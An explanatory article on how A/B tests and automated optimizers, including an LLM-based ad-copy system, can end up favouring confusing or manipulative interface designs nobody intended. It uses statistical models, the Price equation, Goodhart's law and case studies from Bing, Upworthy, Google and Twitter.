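# Manipulative designs that A/B testing and engagement optimization produce without anyone intending them

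## Dark patterns, A/B tests and the metrics that decide them

A dark pattern is an interface design that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make, to the benefit of the service. The designer Harry Brignull started a website collecting examples in 2010. Researchers and regulators now use the term too, but they disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. Many companies choose designs through A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to different users, count the clicks or purchases, and keep the version with the higher count. Some versions win because they confuse or pressure people, and the company then uses a manipulative design that nobody there intended.

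A subscription service, for example, may let people join with one click but put the cancel button several menus deep, so that some who want to leave give up and keep paying. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over its multi-step process for cancelling Prime. An online shop may show a countdown clock for an offer that continues after the clock reaches zero. Mathur and colleagues crawled 11,000 shopping websites and found such clocks on 140 of them, according to *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (Dickinson, 2026). A sign-up form may ask "Do you not wish to opt out?", a double negative that easily leads people to choose the opposite of what they want.

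A false countdown is hard to explain as an accident, and Dickinson takes the ones in the crawl as a sign of intent to mislead. The cancel button and the double negative could be unintended. A team rewarded for reducing cancellations can move the button down the menu a little at a time without anyone deciding to trap customers. A writer who has to fit a legal notice on a phone screen can produce a double negative just by shortening the text.

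### How an A/B test works

An A/B test shows randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares a measured result. Amazon, Facebook, Netflix and other large internet companies each run thousands to tens of thousands of these tests a year, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook on the method (2020).

The following example is invented, and adapts one that Dickinson sketches. A shopping app asks new users whether they want marketing emails. The team starts from a hypothesis: a new layout of this consent screen will get more people to agree. Version A is the existing screen. In version B the "yes" and "no" buttons have changed places, so that "yes" now sits where people expect "no". (Each version in such a comparison is a variant.)

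Software then randomly assigns each user to one of the two variants and shows returning users the same one. With enough people, random assignment will make the two groups much alike in age, patience, fondness for discounts and everything else, so a difference in behaviour too large to be chance must be caused by the screen.

The team also needs a metric, the measured quantity that decides which variant wins. Here it is the share of users who press "yes". Suppose that 10,000 users see each version, and that 2,000 opt in under A and 2,300 under B, or 20% and 23%. Before anyone celebrates, the team checks whether luck could explain the gap. The standard error, which is the typical size of a purely random difference between two groups this large, is

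$$\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.23 \times 0.77}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0058$$

so the gap of 0.03 is about five standard errors wide. If the two screens really had the same effect, a gap at least this large would turn up roughly once in four million tests. That probability is the p-value, and teams commonly call a result statistically significant when it falls below 5%. What remains is the release decision. B has brought in 15% more opt-ins, and the team gives it to everyone.

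The team now knows, with near certainty, that B causes more people to press "yes", but not why. Suppose that under A everyone presses the button they mean to press, so 2,000 users want the emails and 8,000 do not. Suppose also that B changes nobody's mind, but 5% of users press by habit where their button used to be. Then 100 users who want the emails miss out, 400 who don't want them are signed up, and the total is 2,000 − 100 + 400 = 2,300. The dashboard records an improvement of 300, although 500 people got the opposite of what they wanted. A screen that honestly persuaded 300 more people would have produced the same figure, so the team would need a further check, such as a follow-up survey, to distinguish the two.

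### Metrics that stand in for something else

Companies usually want to know about outcomes that are vaguer than a click count and take longer to appear, such as whether a change leaves users better off or will still be earning money in three years. A two-week experiment cannot measure these outcomes, so the team uses a proxy, a metric that stands in for something harder to measure.

Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, advise organisations to agree on one "overall evaluation criterion", a single score that combines their main aims and is used to decide trade-offs between them. They write that it is hard to find quantities that a team can measure in the short term and that also predict long-term goals. For example, if a search engine judges itself by its share of all searches, worse results raise that share because people have to type more queries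 to find an answer, but in the long run users go elsewhere. They prefer to count how often people come back instead.

Many teams also track a guardrail metric and won't release a variant that makes it worse. Kohavi and Longbotham describe a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, of advertisements with extra links to parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue went up, but pages loaded more slowly and user engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more of the screen. Bing's team compensated by showing fewer ads per query on average, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users. The guardrail worked because Bing was already measuring page speed and engagement. A team that counts only opt-ins would see nothing wrong with version B of the consent screen.

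### Retail tricks, nudges and cheap experiments

Manipulative selling is much older than the web. Some of it is lawful and so common that shoppers hardly mind it, such as prices set just below a round number, while other practices are unlawful, such as advertising a closing-down sale at a shop that is not closing. Dark patterns also have newer influences. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) lists behavioural economics, nudging and A/B testing as part of their background.

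From the 1970s, researchers showed that people make predictable errors of judgement. In one experiment, participants wrote down the last two digits of their social security number and then named the most they would pay for a bottle of wine. The arbitrary number shifted their offers by about a factor of three. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein drew on such findings to argue that governments and employers should arrange choices so that these tendencies work in people's favour, while leaving every option open. Businesses used the same findings for their own ends, and did so faster than either supporters or critics of nudging had expected.

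Meanwhile, start-ups wanted users faster than ordinary advertising could supply them. Hotmail, launched in 1996, added a one-line advertisement for its free email to every message its users sent. Successes like this led to "growth hacking", a trade that mixes design, programming and marketing. When a service had signed up most of the people it could reach, growth hackers used their methods to get more money from existing users.

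Cheap experiments brought these strands together by letting designers work out how to apply psychological principles. Designers who know that "people follow the crowd" still need a test to find out whether to write that seven people are looking at a hotel room. They also need one to find out how long a countdown should run to make a buyer hurry without panicking. Such a test takes only a few lines of code. *The rise of deceptive patterns*, on Brignull's Deceptive Design website, describes how much cheaper testing has become. Early in the twentieth century, an advertiser could print two versions of a newspaper ad with different coupons and have clerks count the ones that customers returned. A shop could not rearrange its shelves between one customer and the next. Today anyone can sign up for a testing tool free of charge, and the software reports the winner in a plain sentence, so users don't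 need to understand the statistics.

Heavy reliance on A/B tests can produce unintended dark patterns because most of the metrics track the company's revenue. If a search engine shrinks the "Sponsored" label beside an ad, clicks on the ad may well go up, but the click count doesn't show how many people mistook the ad for an ordinary search result. Pay and promotion add to the pressure to adopt such designs. Deceptive Design points out that in a company that rewards staff for hitting targets, an employee who objects to a winning design has to argue against statistical evidence that it increases revenue.

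### Degrees of missing intent

"Nobody intended it" can mean several things, depending on how much a person contributed to the design and to the decision to keep it.

In the weakest sense of "unintended", a person wrote the variant for a harmless reason. The designer of version B may have swapped the buttons to match another screen in the app. Dickinson's cases include a shop that automatically adds related items to the basket to make checkout quicker, and some customers then pay for things they never noticed. The designer knew what the change did on the screen but did not foresee how it would affect some of the people using it.

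Intent is even weaker when someone keeps a variant without knowing why it won. Dickinson warns that a designer who does not understand a good test result may release a design that succeeds by deceiving users. Such ignorance is common. In 2012 a Bing employee proposed moving the first line of an ad's text into its headline. The idea sat in the backlog for more than six months until a developer tried it because it was easy to code. Within hours it triggered an alert for suspiciously high revenue. The change had in fact raised revenue by 12%, or more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Kohavi, Tang and Xu write that nobody had predicted the gain. Bing's main measures of user experience did not suffer much, so this is an example of surprise rather than manipulation. At Microsoft as a whole, only about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve.

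People who so rarely foresee test results are presumably often wrong about the reasons for them too. Kohavi and Longbotham add that people tend to build a story around a surprisingly good result and celebrate it, but look for flaws when the surprise is a bad one. If so, people will tend to celebrate a variant that wins by confusing users instead of checking the result for flaws.

Furthest from intent, software generates the variant and also chooses it. An optimizer is any procedure, human or automated, that keeps whatever scores higher on a metric. A manager who reads test results every Monday and releases the winners is one. Several kinds need less human choice:

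- A bandit algorithm tests many variants at once and, while the test is still running, sends more and more users to the ones that are doing well.
- Evolutionary page design treats a web page as a list of parts, recombines and randomly alters the parts of the best-scoring pages, and repeats the process on the results.
- A recommender ranks posts, videos or products for each user by the response it predicts, such as a click.
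- Reinforcement learning is training that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a higher numerical reward; Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model in this way to write advertisements.

These procedures differ considerably in how much they leave to people. Kang and Yoganarasimhan (2025) point out in *TextBO* that bandits pick from an existing set of candidates. Facebook and Google have for years offered similar tools. The advertiser loads several versions of an ad, and the tool finds the one that gets the most clicks and shows it to everyone. People still write each version, but Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* notes that the advertiser can then press "run" and walk away.

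In evolutionary design, people supply only the pieces and software combines them. Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation*, describe a site that connects users to online education programmes. Its designers listed nine elements of a page, with two to nine options for each, giving 381,024 possible pages. Over 60 days the software tried 111 of them on live visitors. In a later A/B test, the best one got 43.5% more visitors to take the desired action than the page the designers had already tuned by hand. *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (2020) shows a sign-up box that the same product evolved and calls it "brash and bold, and unlikely to be designed by humans". A brash design need not be deceptive, and Miikkulainen and colleagues attribute much of the gain to colours that drew the eye and made the button clear.

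By 2026 software was also writing the messages being tested. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in use at Meta. The system gives a language model a human-written message and asks for five versions that would do better on a chosen engagement metric. A second model, trained on old A/B tests, ranks the five. The language model uses the ranking to identify what the better versions have in common, then writes five more. The best candidates go into a live test run by a bandit algorithm. In a promotional email test with 5.1 million recipients, 40 of these versions ran against 10 by human writers. The system produced the top six, and recipients opened its best version 45.1% more often than the best human one.

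The ranking model steered the writing but did not predict the winning message, and the one it rated highest came 43rd out of 50. The prompts that Lee and colleagues print contain instructions to increase engagement but no mention of accuracy or the reader's interests. Staff did review the candidates before launch. The published results cover only engagement, so they do not show whether any of the winning emails misled the people who opened them.

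## How choosing the best-scoring variant can favour manipulation

A team that picks the variant with the highest score will, on average, pick one with more of everything that raises the score. If confusing people raises it, the winner will usually be more confusing than the variants it beat, even though the team never thought of confusing anyone. The test result does not show why a particular variant won.

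### What a winning score contains

Suppose a team tests several variants of a page against the current one. The measured gain of each variant is

$$M = B + C + e$$

Here B is real benefit, the part of the gain that comes from people getting something they want. C is the part that comes from people whom the design confuses or pressures. The last term, e, is noise from the random assignment of users to groups. On the consent screen with the swapped buttons, B was zero and C was three percentage points.

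We assume for now that B, C and e vary independently across variants, and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero, so a typical variant is no better or worse than the current page. The standard deviation (sd) measures how widely each one varies, and the variance (Var) is its square. Variances of independent quantities add up, so Var(M) = Var(B) + Var(C) + Var(e).

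The team sees only M. To work out how much C to expect behind a given score, take the covariance of C and M, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. It equals Var(C), because C is one of the three terms in M and has nothing to do with the other two. For normal distributions, the average C among variants that score M is then

$$E[C \mid M] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{Var}(M)} \times M$$

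In other words, if confusion accounts for 40% of the variance in scores, it accounts on average for 40% of any particular gain.

The winner's score depends on how many variants compete. The largest of K draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 averages about 0.56 for K = 2, 1.54 for K = 10 and 2.51 for K = 100. Call this number $a_K$. The winner's score then averages $a_K$ × sd(M), and substituting it for M gives

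$$E[C_{\text{winner}}] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{sd}(M)} \times a_K$$

Replacing Var(C) with Var(B) or Var(e) gives the winner's average benefit or luck, respectively. The derivation doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Going from ten variants to a hundred raises the winner's average confusion by only about 63%.

### A young product and a mature one

Take an invented young product in which benefit and confusion vary equally, with sd(B) = sd(C) = 1 percentage point and sd(e) = 0.5. Then Var(M) = 2.25 and sd(M) = 1.5. In an invented mature product, designers have already made most of the obvious improvements, so sd(B) is only 0.3 while the other two figures stay the same, and sd(M) falls to about 1.16. When a team picks the best of ten variants, the winner contains on average (in percentage points, rounded):

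| | Measured gain | Real benefit | Confusion | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young product | 2.31 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| Mature product | 1.78 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 0.33 |

The winning variant is more confusing in the mature product than in the young one, although the variants tested are equally confusing in both. A very useful variant often beats a very confusing one in the young product, but hardly any variant in the mature product is useful enough to do that. About three quarters of the mature product's measured gain comes from confusion.

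These are averages, so a particular winner may gain nothing from confusion. In the young product, roughly nine in ten winners gain something from it, compared with five in ten variants picked at random.

Whether users end up worse off depends on how much the confusion costs them. Suppose that a point of C does users h times as much harm as a point of B does them good, so that their net gain is B − hC. For the winner this averages

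$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(B) - h\,\mathrm{Var}(C)}{\mathrm{sd}(M)} \times a_K$$

which is negative whenever h is greater than Var(B)/Var(C). That ratio is 1 in the young product and 0.09 in the mature one. In the mature product, then, confusion needs to hurt users only about a tenth as much as real benefit helps them before testing leaves them worse off than if the team had left the page alone. Testing more variants makes the loss bigger, because $a_K$ multiplies the whole expression.

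### Correcting for luck leaves the confusion in

The best-looking result in a batch is usually partly due to luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives several definitions, including the gap between the chosen treatment's estimated and true results. In the young product, that gap averages 0.26 points.

Companies can correct for it. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler, 2026) describes a change that the team running one heavily used part of Amazon made in 2024. Product teams there had been earning credit for roughly the raw result of each test. The new rule instead credited them with the posterior mean, the best estimate of the true effect given the noise. This moves each result towards the average for such tests, and moves noisier results further. Kessler compared five-month periods before and after the change. Teams ran about 15% fewer tests, and sampling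 errors were more than 30% smaller. Launches fell by more than half, but he estimates that the value of testing rose by about 60%. The launch criteria changed at the same time, so he cannot attribute these results to the scoring rule alone, though another part of Amazon that kept raw scores showed no such shift.

The "true effect" in this work is the true effect on the metric, B + C. Applied to the young product, the correction multiplies the winner's 2.31 points by 2/2.25 to give 2.05, which removes the part due to luck but none of the part due to confusion. More precise tests make the problem slightly worse. With no noise, confusion would contribute 1.09 points to the effect of the young product's winner instead of 1.03, and 1.47 instead of 1.33 for the mature product's, because a less confusing variant could no longer win by luck. Kessler also found signs that Amazon's teams moved to bolder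 ideas, whose true effects varied more. His data do not show whether the extra variation was in benefit or in confusion.

### Many rounds

The winner of one test becomes the current page in the next. Suppose every round brings ten new variants with the same spread as before, and their effects add up. After ten rounds, the young product has gained about 10.3 points from real benefit and 10.3 from confusion, while the mature product has gained 1.2 from benefit and 13.3 from confusion. If the team had picked a variant at random each time, confusion would have risen in some rounds and fallen in others, typically ending about 3 points from where it started, as often below as above.

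Each test compares the new page only with the previous one, so no test report contains the total change over ten rounds. For example, a cancel button can move down the menu a little at a time without any report recording how far it has moved overall.

A product may also mature during the testing, and five rounds with the young product's figures followed by five with the mature product's would add 5.7 points of benefit and 11.8 of confusion. This assumes that opportunities to confuse people last longer than opportunities to help them. That is probably the weakest assumption here, because a page has only so many buttons to swap and users learn. If both kinds of opportunity run out at the same rate, the balance between benefit and confusion stays as it was in the young product.

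When most tests find no effect, repeated rounds add confusion very slowly, but they still add it. Effects in established products are small, and Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) note in *A/B Testing* that large platforms often pursue improvements of a fraction of a percent. Suppose sd(B) and sd(C) are both 0.1, sd(e) stays at 0.5, and the team tests one variant at a time, releasing it only if the gain is statistically significant. About 3% of tests then lead to a release, so a thousand tests yield about thirty releases, which together add 1.3 points of confusion and 1.3 of benefit. (The gains measured in those thirty tests add up to about 35 points, nearly all of it luck.) A modest effort to remove confusing designs could therefore remove confusion faster than testing adds it.

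A company can also run hundreds of tests that find nothing and still owe most of its progress to a few big winners. Azevedo and his co-authors analysed about 1,500 experiments at Bing and found that true effects had very fat tails, meaning that huge effects were far more common than a normal distribution would predict. A later overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019), adds that outliers account for a large share of the gains even in a product as mature as Bing. If one of a company's big winners worked by confusing people, much of its progress could come from that confusion, even if most of its other tests found nothing.

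### The Price equation

Biologists have a general formula for what selection does to a population, and it applies to web pages too. The American scientist George Price derived it around 1970. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in the average value of a trait z from one generation to the next is

$$\Delta E(z) = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here w is fitness, the number of copies each parent contributes to the next generation, scaled to average one. The covariance is the part of the change due to selection. The other term, which biologists call transmission, covers any difference between parents and their offspring.

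In an A/B test, the variants are the parents, whatever runs on the site afterwards is the offspring, and the trait is confusion, C. If the team tests ten variants and keeps one, the winner has a fitness of 10 and the other nine have a fitness of 0. Suppose the winner's C is 1.5 and the average of all ten is 0.2. The covariance is then (10 × 1.5)/10 − 0.2 = 1.3, which is the winner's confusion minus the average. Over many tests this difference averages Var(C)/sd(M) × $a_K$, the earlier formula. The transmission term is the change in the winner's confusion after release. It is negative if users get used to the new layout, and positive if a designer copies a winning trick and exaggerates it.

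Gardner also writes the covariance as the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. Selection for confusion therefore requires only that the variants differ in how confusing they are and that the more confusing ones tend to score better on the metric, whatever anyone intends.

The equation is an identity that holds for any two sets that can be matched up in this way, so it cannot predict how confusing a particular company's pages will become. It also covers only one round. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, explains that the abstract equation lacks the information needed to follow several rounds of selection, so doing that requires added assumptions. The ten-round totals above rest on the assumptions that new variation arrives every round and that effects add up.

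### Goodhart's law

This problem with metrics is better known as Goodhart's law, after a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The usual wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

Regressional Goodhart is the form closest to M = B + C + e. Selecting for a high score also selects for whatever makes the score differ from the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant include a version in which the metric has an additional cause that the person choosing has ignored, and here that cause is confusion. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that regressional Goodhart is only unavoidable error and beside the point of Goodhart's law. That fairly describes e, which has no effect once the test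 is over, but not confusion, because a confusing page keeps confusing people for as long as it is up.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the metric reaches values at which its old relation to the goal no longer holds. When 5% of customers cancel each month, a small drop may mean that customers are happier, but a rate near zero may mean that they can't find the cancel button. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't advance the goal. People who like a newsletter open more of its emails, but an alarming subject line gets more opens without making anyone like the newsletter. Adversarial Goodhart involves another person with different aims, such as an employee on a bonus per opt-in who discovers that a confusing layout increases opt-ins and starts using it. Because the employee then knows what the layout does, it is harder to call the result unintended.

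The expected damage depends on how the measure's error is distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the true goal plus an error, and examine whether the measure and the goal still correlate among the highest scores. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a fatter tail than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers becomes negative, and maximizing the measure harms the goal.

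If the goal is B alone, the result for normal distributions looks reassuring, because searching harder for high scores keeps finding more benefit. The result does not apply if the goal is B − hC, because confusion raises the score and lowers the goal, so the discrepancy between the two is not independent of the goal. The fat tails at Bing are a second reason for doubt, because a huge score then usually has one huge cause instead of an even mixture, and the variance formula fails. Test noise is close to normal when millions of people take part, so the huge cause will be either benefit or confusion. If confusion has the fatter tail, the most spectacular winners will mostly be deceptive. The Bing data cannot show which tail is fatter, because they include each idea's effect on a metric but not the reason for it.

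### When selection does not favour confusion

If nobody proposes a confusing variant, Var(C) is zero and the effect disappears. Making confusing variants less extreme also reduces the effect more than proportionally, because the formula uses the variance. If the young product's designers cut sd(C) from 1 to 0.2, the winner's confusion falls from 1.03 points to 0.05. Keeping sd(C) that low takes some skill, because a designer can swap two buttons to match another screen without anyone on the team realizing that the result is confusing, and software that recombines page elements at random doesn't screen out confusing combinations.

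Confusion may also lower the metric. Shoppers who cannot work out how to pay will give up, so a shop that tests its checkout page for completed sales will tend to make it clearer. The consent screen shows what decides the direction. Let p be the share of users who want the emails, and let a fraction r of all users press the wrong button under the new layout. The new layout loses rp of the opt-ins it should have had and gains r(1 − p) that it should not have had, so the opt-in rate changes by

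$$r(1-p) - rp = r(1 - 2p)$$

In the original example p was 20% and r was 5%, which gives the gain of three percentage points. If 80% of users had wanted the emails, the same careless swap would have lowered the metric by three points, and the team would have dropped it. Random mistakes therefore raise the metric only where most people would rather say no. Unintended dark patterns should be most common where the company wants an answer most users don't want to give, such as agreeing to tracking or staying subscribed.

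Benefit (B) and confusion (C) can also be correlated. A saved payment card raises both, because it makes it easier to buy things on purpose and by accident. Hidden delivery charges raise confusion and lower benefit, because they increase sales by withholding information that buyers would have used. With a correlation of −0.5, the young product's winner has less of both than it would if they were independent, about 0.69 points each. The mature product's winner has 1.28 points of confusion and a slightly negative benefit of −0.09. With a correlation of +0.5, the mature product's winner has 1.38 points of confusion and 0.29 of benefit. A negative correlation reverses the selection for confusion only if it is below −sd(C)/sd(B), which is possible only if benefit varies more than confusion does.

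### Users who leave

Perhaps the strongest objection is that people notice when a company has tricked them and leave, so the metric falls and the confusing variant loses. To include this in the model, let d be the share of the confusion gain that departures cancel before the test ends, so that M = B + (1 − d)C + e. If departures cancel half the gain, the winner's confusion falls from 1.03 points to 0.63 in the young product and from 1.33 to 1.00 in the mature one. Selection for confusion stops only when d reaches 1, and it reverses above 1, where the trick loses more than it gains during the test.

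Many users leave too late for the test to record it. Azevedo et al. report that Bing typically tests an idea for one week. Someone who joins a paid plan by mistake may not notice until the first monthly bill, or until an annual renewal. By then the variant has won, and the team may have replaced it several times. Longer experiments detect some of these departures.

Other users leave during the test, but the result does not show it. In the consent-screen test, 400 people out of 10,000 signed up for emails they did not want. If one in eight of them deletes the app within the test period, the app loses 50 users, or half a percentage point. If about 90% of users normally stay until the test ends, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is 0.42 points, so a half-point loss is hard to distinguish from chance, while the gain in opt-ins is about five standard errors. The team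 may not be tracking deletions at all, since often one team is responsible for sign-ups and another for keeping customers. Annoyed users may also warn friends in the comparison group, and if both groups shrink equally, the test shows no difference.

Customer departures don't correct a manipulative design when people have nowhere else to go, or when the design works by stopping them from leaving. If a team tests a longer cancellation process and counts how many customers remain, every customer who gives up halfway through cancelling improves the new version's score.

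## What winning designs look like in the records

To show that testing produced a dark pattern nobody intended, a researcher has to establish that the manipulative feature raised the metric, that the company adopted it because of a test, and that nobody there meant to manipulate users. A randomised experiment can settle the first point. The second requires a record of the decision, and the third requires evidence of what the people involved knew and wanted. Most published cases supply evidence for only one or two of these points.

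### Worse products that scored higher

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user went up by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads were now more relevant compared with the bad results.

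Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and many projects had incentives to increase them. A team that judged the experiment by those numbers alone would have released the bug. Kohavi and colleagues looked for a better metric by splitting the monthly query count into three factors:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

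A session is a run of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users is not a useful metric in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. Fewer queries per session can mean that people found their answer sooner or that they gave up. The remaining metric to increase is sessions per user, which measures how often people come back.

The Bing case is good evidence that a worse product can raise a company's metrics without anyone intending it, but not that testing gets such products released, because Bing treated the result as a fault. Kohavi and colleagues give no sample size or duration for the experiment, so readers cannot judge how precise the figures are or how soon users would have started to leave. Poor search results frustrate people more than they mislead them, so they would have been a borderline dark pattern even if Bing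 had kept them.

A 30% jump is also easy to notice. Kohavi explains in a later textbook, also titled *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, that alerts for suspiciously high revenue usually point to a serious bug, such as a page that loads only the ads. Typical gains are under 1%, according to *Power Analysis is Essential* (2025), so a bug that raised revenue by half a percent could easily be mistaken for a good idea.

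A former Amazon employee recalls that pop-up ads won their A/B tests and stayed on the site for months, until staff could show that the ads were hurting customers' long-term happiness and the company's revenue. The account includes no figures, and pop-ups are more annoying than deceptive. But unlike the Bing case, this is an example of a company keeping a harmful design because of its test results.

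### Negative headlines

Editors at Upworthy, a website that pioneered clickbait, commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story. Upworthy then tested the most promising ones on randomly chosen visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 22,743 of these experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. They removed experiments with only one headline, many of which had tested images instead. This left 12,448 experiments with 53,699 headlines, which had been shown about 205 million times. They used a dictionary to count positive and negative words and compared the click rates of different headlines for the same story, adjusting for length and complexity.

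In a headline of average length (about 15 words), each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times Upworthy showed the headline.

An editor could not have noticed this effect in a single test. The average headline received about 52 clicks. One negative word would account for roughly one of them, while chance alone would typically move the total by about seven. Choosing winners would still have slightly favoured negative headlines, as the selection model predicts for small effects.

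Upworthy marketed itself as a source of positive news, so it probably didn't set out to make its headlines more negative. But Robertson and colleagues measured what readers clicked on, and their regression does not show whether the headlines became more negative over those two years. It is evidence that negative wording increases clicks, but not that testing changed what Upworthy published.

Negative wording isn't necessarily manipulative either. In one Upworthy experiment, a headline that asked readers to imagine being raped at work and silenced by their boss got a click rate of 0.92%. Another headline for the same story appealed to readers who support the troops, and got 0.21%. The first headline is more upsetting, but it also tells readers more about the subject. Because Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words, some of the apparent effect of negative words may come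 from differences in how much the headlines tell readers.

Words associated with sadness raised the click rate, but words associated with fear lowered it and anger had no clear effect, so alarming headlines did not always get more clicks. Click rates also fell as the site got older, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that readers may have got used to the style. The data contain no information about individual readers, so they can't show whether anyone felt misled or worse after clicking.

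### Scarcity messages that may be true

Online shops have tested messages that look much more like familiar dark patterns. Browne and Swarbrick Jones (2017), in *What works in e-commerce*, combined more than 6,700 experiments, mainly from retail and travel sites, and grouped them by the type of change. Marketing Dive reported these average effects on revenue per visitor:

| Type of change | Average effect |
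|---|---|
| Scarcity (pointing out that stock is low) | +2.9% |
| Social proof (showing what other customers are buying) | +2.3% |
| Urgency (setting a time limit) | +1.5% |
| Page redesign | +0.2% |
| Changes to buttons | −0.2% |
| Changes to navigation | −0.2% |

Both researchers worked for Qubit, which sells personalisation software. The accounting firm PwC checked the data and method, but VentureBeat's *Analysis of 2 billion user stories explains how to compete with Amazon* (2017) notes that Qubit had a clear interest in the results.

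The gains from scarcity and social proof messages are large by the standards of A/B tests, but they don't prove that manipulation works. Suppose a shopper plans to come back on Friday to buy a jacket. If the site truthfully tells her that only two are left, she can buy one before they sell out. If the shop has hundreds in stock, the same message rushes her for no reason. Either sale adds the same amount to revenue per visitor. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to know which messages were true or find out later whether buyers regretted their purchases.

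A single page can also combine persuasion with deception. Deceptive Design describes persuasive text followed by a pre-ticked box. The text convinces some users, and some of the others don't notice the box. The company therefore has two chances to get each user's agreement, which is one reason to expect deceptive designs to win A/B tests. This argument is based on how such pages work, without data on how often they win.

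The evidence on time limits is mixed. *Examining the Efficacy of Time Scarcity Marketing Promotions in Online Retail* reports experiments and a meta-analysis suggesting that limited-time offers may not have the positive effects online that earlier research found in physical shops. The two findings may be compatible, because consumer interest is a different outcome from revenue and a 1.5% effect is very hard to detect. If 3% of a shop's visitors buy something, an experiment needs about 2.3 million visitors per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5% relative increase in purchases. One with a few hundred participants would almost certainly miss it. Even so, urgency has weaker support than the other two kinds of message.

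These experiments are also poor evidence about unintended manipulation. A shop that adds a countdown usually intends to hurry its customers, and the test only shows whether the countdown worked.

### Google's black ad labels

A 2020 change to Google's search page is better evidence that testing can lead to a release, although Google published very little about the tests. On 13 January, Google added favicons, the small icons that identify websites, beside ordinary desktop results. It put a bold black "Ad" label next to the web address in ads. Digiday's *Google’s latest search results change further blurs what’s an ad* observed that this label looked similar to a favicon, which made ads harder to distinguish from ordinary results.

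Google had introduced the design on phones in May 2019, saying it wanted to help people understand where information came from. It then tested the desktop version for months, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Favicons & Black Ad Label Now Live On Desktop Search* (2020). After users complained, Google announced on 24 January, eleven days after the launch, that it would try other positions for the favicons. Fox Business' *Google backtracks on new Search results design after backlash* quotes Google as saying that "early tests of the design for desktop were positive".

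Google did not explain what "positive" meant. Users may have found what they wanted faster, or clicked more ads, or both. The search marketer Rand Fishkin suspected that the design was meant to raise click-through rates. That is plausible, but there are no public figures for ad clicks or for how many people mistook an ad for an ordinary result. Favourable tests seem to have helped a confusing design reach the public, but it is not known whether the confusion raised Google's metrics, and the company and its critics disagree about the intent.

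The complaints came after months of testing. Either Google's measurements had not detected the confusion, or Google knew about it and judged it acceptable. Google responded with more tests, and Engadget's *Google vows to make Search 'better' after redesign backlash* (2020) noted that it was unclear how the company would mark ads in later versions.

### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted to see

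Researchers can study social media feeds without a company's test records by collecting the posts a user would see and asking the user about them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person. The algorithm chose these largely by predicting engagement, such as replies and retweets. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

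The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations (the usual spread of answers about the recent tweets).

| What participants reported | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Their own feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
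| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Twitter's randomised experiments had found that the engagement-based feed made people spend more time on the site than the chronological one. It also matched people's stated preferences slightly better for tweets as a whole, but it did worse for political tweets, where engagement was a poor proxy for what people said they wanted.

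Participants in the study by Milli and colleagues reported more happiness, anger, sadness and anxiety after reading the algorithm's tweets. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious. They reasoned that platforms use A/B tests to find algorithms that keep users coming back, and that people return to things that make them feel good, but this testing had evidently not removed the anger.

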